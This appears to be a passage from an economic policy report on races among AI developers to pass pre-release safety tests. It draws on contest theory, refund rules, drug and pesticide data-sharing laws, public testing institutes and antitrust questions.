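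The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of control that it describes:

- controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

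The wording is weak. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" have these controls, and that the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding.

The accord also doesn't keep anyone out. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Two months later Amazon released a new model, Ergo. The regular meetings may matter more for competition than the controls do. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that they could let companies cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust law.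 Companies that set standards together could also make them hard for newcomers to meet, though the accord doesn't oblige newcomers to follow them.

### When the government holds a model back

The American government has interfered with sales more directly, but without giving the first developer any advantage. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone in response, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the government considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The government approved access "customer by customer".

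De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, puts the shutdown of Anthropic's models at 19 days and OpenAI's restricted release at two weeks. For the last few days of June, neither company could sell its newest model freely. Anthropic had reached that level of ability first and was also the first company the government stopped.

An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes. But Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The government finished the framework for these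 reviews by early August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether every developer faces the same standard. A review that takes 30 days for all developers doesn't change the order in which they finish. If it takes 10 days for one developer and 40 for another, the reviewer may decide who comes first, and developers would have a reason to spend money on lobbying as well as on tests.

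### Laws that do reward the first

In the United States, the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 rewards the first company to win approval of a drug for a rare disease. Several companies may develop the same drug for the same disease, but once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves one company's version, it generally will not approve that drug for that disease from anyone else for seven years.

Even a company with orphan drug exclusivity can face competition for the same patients. A rival may sell a different drug for the disease, or a version of the same drug that the FDA judges clinically superior. In 1985 the FDA approved a human growth hormone from Genentech. In 1987 it approved one from Eli Lilly that differed by a single amino acid, and treated it as a different drug. A regulator that gave a developer exclusive rights for an AI system would have to decide how different a rival's system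 must be to count as a different system. That seems harder than it is for drugs, because AI developers change their software every few weeks.

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 offers a shorter prize for generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name drugs. The first company to file a complete application that challenges the brand's patents can get 180 days on the market before the FDA approves later challengers. The reward therefore goes to the first company to apply, as long as it later passes. The brand's owner can still sell its own generic version during the 180 days. The Federal Trade Commission found in *Authorized Generic Drugs* (2011) that this competition cut the first generic's revenue by 40 to 52 percent on average.

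The 180 days of exclusivity also led applicants to compete purely on speed. In guidance issued in 2003, the FDA described applicants who had camped beside one of its buildings, some for more than three weeks, to be first in line. This was wasteful because camping did not make any drug safer. The FDA responded by letting everyone who applied on the first day share the 180 days.

Little is known about how much the losers in these races spend in total, because the FDA generally keeps unapproved applications confidential and companies seldom publish the cost of a single project. A generic company owes the FDA's application fee ($321,920 in fiscal year 2025) whether or not it is first. It also pays for studies that compare its copy with the original, and often for a patent lawsuit. An orphan drug company pays for clinical trials, though a federal tax credit covers a quarter of the qualifying costs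 even if a rival wins.

Most of these costs are sunk, but the losers can often recover something. A later generic can go on sale after 180 days, and an orphan drug that lost the race for one disease may work for another. Congress also wanted the two laws to get companies to test drugs with too few patients to repay the cost, and to take on patent suits that would otherwise benefit every later generic maker. An AI prize would lack this purpose, because a leading AI developer already has a large market and, as the cost estimates above suggest, can easily afford the tests.

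### How soon rivals catch up

Customers could still give the first developer a monopoly, even though the law does not. One way to judge whether they do is to measure how long a leading model stays ahead.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

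Three months is half the head start that American law gives the first generic drug. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are also about three months apart. But benchmark scores may make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Benchmarks cover only tasks that someone has thought to test, and a company may pay a lot for the model that fails least often on other tasks. Developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so a rival that matches the best model on sale has not necessarily matched the leader's best model.

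### Whether customers stay

OpenAI had the clearest early lead of any developer. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, several months before Anthropic and Google opened their chatbots to the public. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated companies' spending on language models in its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*.

| Developer | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
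| OpenAI | 50 percent | 27 percent |
| Anthropic | 12 percent | 40 percent |
| Google | 7 percent | 21 percent |

Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution, but revenue figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic took in more in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI did in all of 2025. OpenAI's head start clearly did not keep competitors out of the market, although these figures don't show which company is bigger now because they cover different periods.

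Individual customers switch providers less often than the market shares suggest. In a Menlo survey from mid-2025, only 11 percent of teams had switched providers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Such low switching is consistent with large shifts in market share if most spending is new and customers can move work between providers without leaving any of them. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37 percent of the technology chiefs surveyed were using five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier.

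All these surveys are at least a year old and cover companies, not households. A person who pays for one chatbot subscription has less reason than a company to keep a second.

### Three reasons a lead might last

Choi and colleagues give three reasons why the first firm to launch might get a larger share of the market, though not all of it.

The first is user data. Users correct a model, rephrase their questions and reveal what they prefer, and the developer can use this to improve the next version, which then attracts more users. Choi and colleagues cite the Portuguese competition authority, which thinks such data matters most for rare requests that a developer cannot foresee. High-quality public text may also run short, which would make a developer's private data more valuable. However, Kimi's developer came within three months of the leaders with far fewer users than OpenAI, so user data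 is evidently not essential for high benchmark scores. It could still matter for the rare requests that benchmarks miss.

The second reason is switching costs. An assistant that has learned a person's habits is hard to replace, and so is a model that a company has built into its software. This argument has probably become stronger since Menlo's survey, because agents now handle email and purchases through their users' accounts. Some of the technology chiefs Andreessen Horowitz interviewed had already found that agents made it harder to change models. A law that let users take their data to a new provider would make switching easier.

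The third is that AI speeds up AI research, so a developer with a better model can build the next one sooner. If this effect is strong enough, it could give one developer sole access to the market, and this possibility is the best argument for treating the race as winner-take-all.

### What a second prize does

If the second developer to pass also gets customers, the two have less to compete for. Take an invented example in which the first developer to pass gets $700 million of a $1,000 million market and the second gets $300 million. In a decisive race under the all-pay rule, a developer that spends nothing still gets $300 million. If it spends x million dollars, it expects a profit of 300 + 400 × F(x) − x million dollars, where F(x) is the probability that its rival spends less.

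As before, every amount a developer might choose must have the same expected profit, which is now $300 million, up from zero. So F(x) = x/400, and each budget is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to $400 million. Together the two developers spend $400 million on average, down from $1,000 million.

The next table gives total spending by two developers for three ways of dividing the same market, in millions of dollars.

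| First and second prize | Decisive, all-pay | Decisive, winner-pays | Lottery, all-pay | Lottery, winner-pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 333 |
| 700 and 300 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 133 |
| 550 and 450 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 33 |

A second prize lowers spending by the same proportion under both rules, so the same rule still costs more, but by a smaller amount. In the lottery, the winner-pays rule saves $167 million when the winner takes all but only $17 million when the prizes are nearly equal.

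The saving disappears if a third developer competes for the same two prizes and whoever comes last gets nothing. A developer that spends nothing then earns nothing, and total spending in the decisive all-pay race returns to $1,000 million on average. The developer in second place spends an average of $330 million to get $300 million. In general, n equal developers spend the sum of all the prizes minus n times the smallest, because each could get the smallest prize without spending anything.

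As a rough illustration, suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competed as equals for $1,000 million of profit, divided in proportion to Menlo's figures for their 2025 market shares. The smallest prize would be about $240 million, and the three would spend about $280 million in total competing for rank. If a fourth developer could take any of the three places, and the one left out earned nothing, the four would spend the whole $1,000 million. The number of developers with a realistic chance of a place therefore matters as much as how the market is divided among those that get one.

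If the test costs a fixed $100 million, dividing the market equally still attracts ten developers, but they waste much less of their spending because all ten can sell the systems they tested.

### An experiment with shared prizes

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) tested whether people spend less when they share a prize. The 144 participants, all Purdue University students, competed in random pairs for 20 rounds of each of three contests. In every round, each participant had 100 francs of play money and chose an effort between 0 and 100. An effort of e cost e²/100 francs whatever the result, so all three contests were all-pay. The computer multiplied each effort by a random number to determine the participant's performance.

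The contests differed in how they awarded the prize of 100 francs. In one, the better performer won the whole prize. In another, a lottery awarded the whole prize, with odds in proportion to performance. In the third, the two contestants shared the prize in proportion to performance. Half of the sessions had low noise, with random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5, and the rest had high noise, with numbers between 0 and 2.

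With low noise, average effort was 62.4 when the better performance won, 51.3 in the lottery and 45.2 when the pair shared the prize. With high noise, the averages were 51.2, 46.1 and 42.4. Each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, so effort is not the same as spending. The table shows total spending per pair in francs, calculated by subtracting the pair's average earnings from the 100 francs each pair always received.

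| Contest | Low noise: equilibrium | Low noise: observed | High noise: equilibrium | High noise: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance takes all | 100 | 87 | 50 | 58 |
| Lottery | 24 | 61 | 19 | 48 |
| Shared in proportion | 24 | 46 | 19 | 42 |

In theory, the lottery and the shared prize should lead to the same spending if people care only about their average earnings. In practice, sharing the prize reduced spending by about a quarter with low noise and an eighth with high noise. People still spent roughly twice the equilibrium amount when the prize was shared.

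A taste for winning may explain some of this. In a separate task, participants could spend up to 100 francs trying to win a prize worth nothing, and almost 60 percent spent something. Those who spent the most in this task also spent more in the three main contests. If executives feel the same way about having the best model, dividing the market would not end the race.

The shared prize in this experiment differs from a guaranteed second prize because a participant who made no effort got no share, whereas the loser in the $700 million and $300 million example gets its $300 million without spending anything. The experiment is closer to a market where customers spread their work across several models and give more of it to the better ones. In theory, such a market brings no saving over a lottery for the whole prize, so the saving that Cason and colleagues observed is encouraging.

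### The case for a decisive lead

Today's market shares may be a poor guide to a race for much more powerful systems. Choi and colleagues cite an argument by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra that a leader whose AI speeds up its research could keep extending its lead until it dominates the market. Second place would then be worth nothing, even if several developers had passed the test.

There is evidence that the speed-up has begun. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If a developer with a three-month lead worked at double speed for a year while its rival did not, its lead would grow to 15 months of the rival's progress.

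Even a small chance of a decisive lead can dominate a developer's plans. Suppose first place has a 95 percent chance of being worth $400 million more than second, as in the example above, and a 5 percent chance of bringing sole control of a market worth $100 billion. The expected prize is $5.38 billion, of which $5 billion comes from the unlikely case. Developers that believe these odds will race as if the winner took everything, even if the market has never worked that way.

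This argument is weakest in assuming that the rival doesn't speed up too. Suppose research doubles in speed once a developer's model reaches a certain level, and the rival gets there three months after the leader. During those months the leader makes six months' worth of ordinary progress, so the gap in ability doubles. But then the rival also works at double speed and still reaches each later level three months after the leader, so faster research by itself increases the lead in ability but not in time.

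The measurements fit this reply so far. Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025, and Raschka found the same lag in December 2026, after a year in which research sped up considerably. But the two estimates used different indexes, and unreleased models could hide a growing gap.

A lead would become decisive only if the leader used those three months to stop others from following. It might do this, for instance, by buying up the supply of chips or by making discoveries that rivals could not copy or repeat. But a safety test before sale would have little influence on such a race, because a developer can use a model for its own research without selling it. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a model this way, but the promise is voluntary. The first company to pass the test also might not be the one with the strongest system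 in its own laboratory.

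## Refunds, shared tests and public testing

A regulator can change who pays for safety tests without changing the value of first place. It could arrange refunds for some developers or let several developers share a test. Economists have worked out in some detail how refunds affect spending. Test sharing has a longer record in chemicals law than in AI.

### Refunds in a lottery

*Tullock's contest with reimbursements* (Matros and Armanios, 2009) compares refunds to winners with refunds to losers in Tullock's lottery. Net of refunds, contestants spend the most when the winner gets its money back and the least when the losers do. *Optimal reimbursement schemes in contests* (Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to two unequal contestants and to refunds paid by a rival instead of an outside fund.

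The table applies their formulas to two developers, each with a prize of $1,000 million. Total spending is what the developers spend before refunds, and the loser's bill is what the loser pays after all refunds. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Refund | Total spending | Paid by outside fund | Loser's bill | Each developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
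| Outside fund repays the loser | 667 | 333 | 0 | 333 |
| Winner repays the loser | 500 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Outside fund repays the winner | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Loser repays half of the winner's budget | 1,000 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Outside fund repays half of both budgets | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Each repays half of the other's budget | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

When an outside fund repays the loser, each developer spends $333 million on testing, the same as its pledge under the winner-pays rule. But both developers carry out their tests, rather than only the winner, so total spending is $667 million instead of $333 million. Without a refund, it would be $500 million.

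If the winner repays the loser, neither developer changes its budget. A developer that spends x against a rival's y has a chance x/(x + y) of winning and repaying y, and a chance y/(x + y) of losing and getting x back. The expected payment and the expected refund are equal, so they cancel. The refund protects the loser from a large bill without giving anyone a new reason to spend or to enter the race.

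Refunding the winner with outside money has a much stronger effect. A developer's expected profit becomes x(V − y)/(x + y), which rises with x as long as the rival spends less than V. Each developer therefore keeps raising its budget until the other has spent the value of the prize. The winner then gains $1,000 million and the loser is out $1,000 million.

An outside fund that repays a share of both budgets makes effort cheaper for the developers. If the fund repays 90 percent, the developers would spend $5,000 million and pay $500 million of it themselves. Total spending grows without limit as the share approaches 100 percent.

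More spending could be welcome if it improved safety, but it could also be excessive. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Kovenock and Lu in which suppliers invest in quality before they know who will get a contract. Repaying the losers' investment raises quality and the suppliers' profits, but lowers the combined gain of buyer and suppliers. Because the suppliers no longer bear the full cost of extra quality, they provide some that is worth less than it costs. A safety fund could likewise pay for too much testing, unless the extra tests also protected people outside the contract.

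### Refunds between unequal developers

Suppose first place is worth $1,000 million to the stronger developer and $600 million to the weaker one. If an outside fund repays the loser in full, total spending rises from $375 million to $517 million, and the stronger developer is still more likely to win. If the fund repays the winner instead, the stronger developer spends $600 million and the weaker one $1,000 million, so the weaker one wins 62.5 percent of the time. Total spending is then $1,600 million, of which the fund pays $850 million on average.

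The reversal follows from the profit formula above. The stronger developer can gain by changing its spending unless the weaker one spends exactly $1,000 million, so the weaker one must spend that amount. *Sad-Loser contests* (Matros, 2012) finds several equilibria in such races. Chowdhury and colleagues note that in some of them, one contestant spends more than the prize is worth to its rival and drives that rival out. The remaining contestant is then sure to win and get its money back, so the public pays even though only one developer is competing.

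Refunding the loser with outside money usually reduces what the developers themselves pay. The exception is when one prize is much larger than the other, because the refund keeps a weak developer in the race and the leader has to respond. Chowdhury and colleagues write that this happens once one prize is 23.4 times the other, but in their simulations the change occurs at prizes of 100 and 23.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

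A deposit that only the winner gets back also works as a refund. Kang and Unwin show that such a deposit makes bidders in an all-pay auction bid more and pay more in total. If two developers each know only their own prize, which is equally likely to be any amount up to $1,000 million, they pay $333 million in total without a deposit. With a deposit of $100 million, Kang and Unwin's formula gives a total of $533 million.

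But under the formula, every developer takes part, even one that has a prize of $400 million and expects to lose $20 million. Developers with prizes below about $270 million do best to stay out. If they do, total payments are only $380 million. About $53 million of that is forfeited deposits, which are a transfer, so actual spending on the race is $327 million, slightly less than before.

All of this is theory, and Chowdhury and colleagues point out that there are few experiments on refunds. In the experiments described earlier, people often spent well above the equilibrium level.

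### Who pays in a lawsuit

Courts have long used rules that shift costs between rivals. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, while in Britain the loser also pays the winner's. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2005) compares these rules with several others. In its model, two sides claim the same asset, and each knows only what the asset is worth to itself. The side with the better case wins, and better cases cost more, so the side that spends more always wins.

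That makes a lawsuit a decisive race with private prizes. In the table, each prize is again equally likely to be anywhere up to $1,000 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what a party with a prize of $600 million or $900 million spends and the averages for all parties.

| Rule | Prize of 600 | Prize of 900 | Average total spending | Average profit per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | 180 | 405 | 333 | 167 |
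| Winner also pays the loser's costs | 200 | 300 | 333 | 167 |
| Loser also pays the winner an amount equal to the loser's own costs | 147 | 469 | 333 | 167 |
| Loser also pays half of the winner's costs | 294 | 937 | 667 | 0 |
| Winner also pays the loser an amount equal to the winner's own costs | 98 | 180 | 167 | 250 |

Average total spending depends only on how much the winner pays for each dollar of its own costs. Compared with paying the full dollar, paying 50 cents doubles average spending and paying two dollars halves it. Under the British rule the winner pays nothing, so the formula gives no upper limit on spending. How the loser's costs are treated affects who spends more and who spends less, but not the average.

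In 1991 a council chaired by Dan Quayle, then the American vice-president, proposed the rule in the third row. The council expected it to reduce legal spending, because each dollar a losing party spent would cost that party two dollars. Baye and colleagues find that parties with little at stake do spend less, but those with a lot at stake spend more, and the two effects cancel.

The lottery model, in which the outcome depends partly on chance, gives the same results for refunds between rivals. In both models, total spending doubles when the loser must repay half of the winner's costs and stays the same when the winner must repay the loser. In the earlier model of tests with a fixed price, entry also stays the same when the winner repays the losers. Because the models agree, a refund from the winner is the most predictable way to protect losers, provided someone checks the bills they submit.

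The rule in the last row halves spending per case, but the lower cost makes suing more attractive, so the number of cases rises. Baye and colleagues conclude that the total cost to society could rise or fall. In a testing race, the rule would also attract developers that hoped mainly to collect the winner's payment. If the winner had spent its money on safety, the rule would penalise it for every extra test.

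### Paying for a rival's data

American pesticide law, known as FIFRA, makes companies share the cost of tests after the event. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scientific data to support it. A later applicant may submit its own data or rely on what an earlier one submitted. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) sets out what it owes in each period:

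- For 10 years after the first registration of a new active ingredient, nobody else may rely on the supporting data without the owner's permission. Adding minor uses can extend this by up to three years.
- For 15 years after a company submits data, others may rely on it once any exclusive period is over, but must first offer to pay.
- After that, anyone may rely on the data free of charge.

The applicant only needs to have made an offer, so the owner can't block a rival by holding out for a high price. If the two don't agree, an arbitrator decides the amount. Courts can't review the decision except for fraud or similar misconduct. An owner that doesn't get its money can ask the EPA to cancel the rival's registration. The law firm Taft warns in *Think Before You Cite* that an applicant may not know what it will owe when it chooses to rely on a rival's data.

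This arrangement lets the first company recover part of a cost that would otherwise be sunk. Suppose it spent $100 million on data and an arbitrator makes a follower pay half. The first company's net cost falls to $50 million, and nobody repeats the tests. The arrangement may also give companies a weak incentive to wait for someone else to pay first, since waiting saves $50 million when $1,000 million is at stake for being first.

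During the 10 years of exclusive use, a rival without permission must wait or repeat the tests, which is the duplication that compensation was meant to avoid. But exclusivity also gives the first company a stronger reason to test. An AI law could copy the compensation rule without the exclusive period, since leading developers already have enough reason to test and 10 years would outlast many generations of models.

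The EU's chemicals law, REACH, asks companies that make the same chemical to submit their data jointly from the start, under the principle of "one substance, one registration". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) tightened the rules on how they divide the costs. Their agreements should list and justify the cost of each study, and adjust everyone's share when another company joins, according to Citeline's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties*. A newcomer can also demand a breakdown of the study and administrative costs behind the price, according to AgroPages' *EU clarifies REACH data-sharing principles* (2016).

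If two companies have split the cost of a $100 million study, a third company pays $33 million and each of the first two gets back $17 million. A fourth pays $25 million, and the other three get back $8 million each. The study costs $100 million however many companies use it. The overall savings from these laws are harder to estimate, because nobody observes the tests that companies would otherwise have repeated. The EPA's manual calls the data "very costly" but gives no figure.

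### What AI developers could share

Two companies that sell the same chemical can rely on the same toxicity study, but AI developers have different models, and a result for one model doesn't show that another is safe. Tests, attacks on safeguards, and monitoring during training therefore have to be done separately for each model.

A shared model is the closest parallel to a shared chemical. If 50 companies build products on one supplier's model, they could rely on the supplier's tests for dangerous knowledge and test only what they had changed. Developers of separate models could still share what goes into a test: the questions, the software that marks the answers, the simulated computer networks for hacking tests, and experts' work on what a dangerous answer looks like.

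In the earlier example, a reusable test cost $60 million to build and $40 million for each developer to run. Three developers that each build and run their own test spend $300 million in total. If they share one test, they spend $60 million once and $40 million each, or $180 million in total.

With free entry, most of the saving disappears. Without sharing, ten developers enter and spend $1,000 million in total. With sharing, developers keep entering as long as their expected winnings cover $40 million plus their share of the $60 million, so 23 enter and spend $980 million in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra 13 can sell what they tested.

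Sharing tests also has drawbacks for safety. Developers can more easily train on a test they all hold, and they will all miss the same faults, as in the earlier example of two developers that used one method. They could avoid part of this problem by sharing the tools and leaving a separate, secret set of questions with an outside evaluator.

### Testing at public expense

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, already test leading models at public expense. In late 2024 the two institutes, under their earlier names, published the results of joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The tests focused on national security risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. The developers took part voluntarily, but still had to provide access and staff time and do their own tests for everything else.

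In theory, a free test is an outside refund to every developer, win or lose, so it would attract extra entrants, as refunds to losers did in the 20-developer example. The institutes avoid this because they choose which models to test and few companies can build a leading model. Their budgets are also far too small to test everyone's models.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The models were already on sale, so the exercise didn't decide who could launch, and it added tests instead of replacing any. It was useful because each company had developed its tests around its own models, and a rival's tests might find faults that its own had missed.

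A common evaluator could combine public and shared testing. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the laboratories. One evaluator for all developers would build each test once and could apply the same standard to everyone. But its blind spots would affect testing at every developer, which is an argument for having at least two evaluators.

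If the evaluator charges only developers that launch, their fees must also cover the tests of those that don't, so the result resembles a refund from the winner. If the government pays, the evaluator needs some other way to turn away developers with little chance of success.

### The antitrust problem

Shared testing requires rivals to cooperate, and competition authorities are suspicious of that for good reason. In a decisive race, two equal developers together spend the whole $1,000 million prize. If they agreed to spend only $100 million each, they would make $800 million between them. The fall in spending alone would not show whether the agreement had eliminated duplicated tests or work that would have given customers better systems sooner.

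Developers that share a set of test questions can still compete on everything else. An agreement on launch dates or the speed of research would do more to slow the race, but it would also restrict competition more. REACH makes a similar distinction, requiring companies to share technical data but instructing them not to exchange information about production capacity, sales volumes or market shares.

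In the United States, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders in support of an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

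American courts generally protect companies that ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. That protection doesn't cover a private deal to slow down while they wait for the rule, so the case may depend on whether the subscribers can show there was a deal.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which test data developers may exchange. It would be enough for shared tests, but probably not for a common limit on speed, which is safer for companies if a law imposes it.

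### Testing one system at a time

Testing systems one at a time and stopping at the first pass means fewer tests on average, as the fixed-price examples showed. Suppose two developers each have an even chance of passing a $100 million test, and the first to pass gets the $1,000 million prize. Testing one at a time costs them a combined $150 million on average, compared with $200 million if both test at once.

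But the developers now have a reason to compete for first place in the queue. The first developer expects to make $400 million. The second gets a chance only half the time, so it expects $200 million. If first place goes to whoever spends more on getting ready, the two will together spend an average of $200 million competing for it, which brings the total to $350 million. The problem is worse when systems are likely to pass. If both are certain to pass, second place is worthless, and the developers spend $900 million competing for first.

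Drawing lots for the first place avoids this expense. An auction would avoid it too, because the money would go to the treasury. Both work only if the regulator knows in advance which developers to include. Otherwise, companies with nothing ready to test would join the draw.

Testing systems in order of arrival can also make them less safe. Suppose another month of work would raise a developer's chance of passing from 50 to 80 percent, but the developer would lose its place at the front of the queue. It expects to make $400 million by submitting the weaker system first, and $350 million by submitting the better one behind a rival that fails half the time. It therefore submits the weaker system. If it had to put down a deposit and forfeit it for failing the test, it would wait and submit the better system only if the deposit exceeded $125 million.

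Testing developers one at a time also takes longer. If the law lets both developers sell, the second needs its test anyway, so queuing saves only the evaluator's capacity. A four-week wait would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $264 million by the earlier estimate, more than twice the price of the test.
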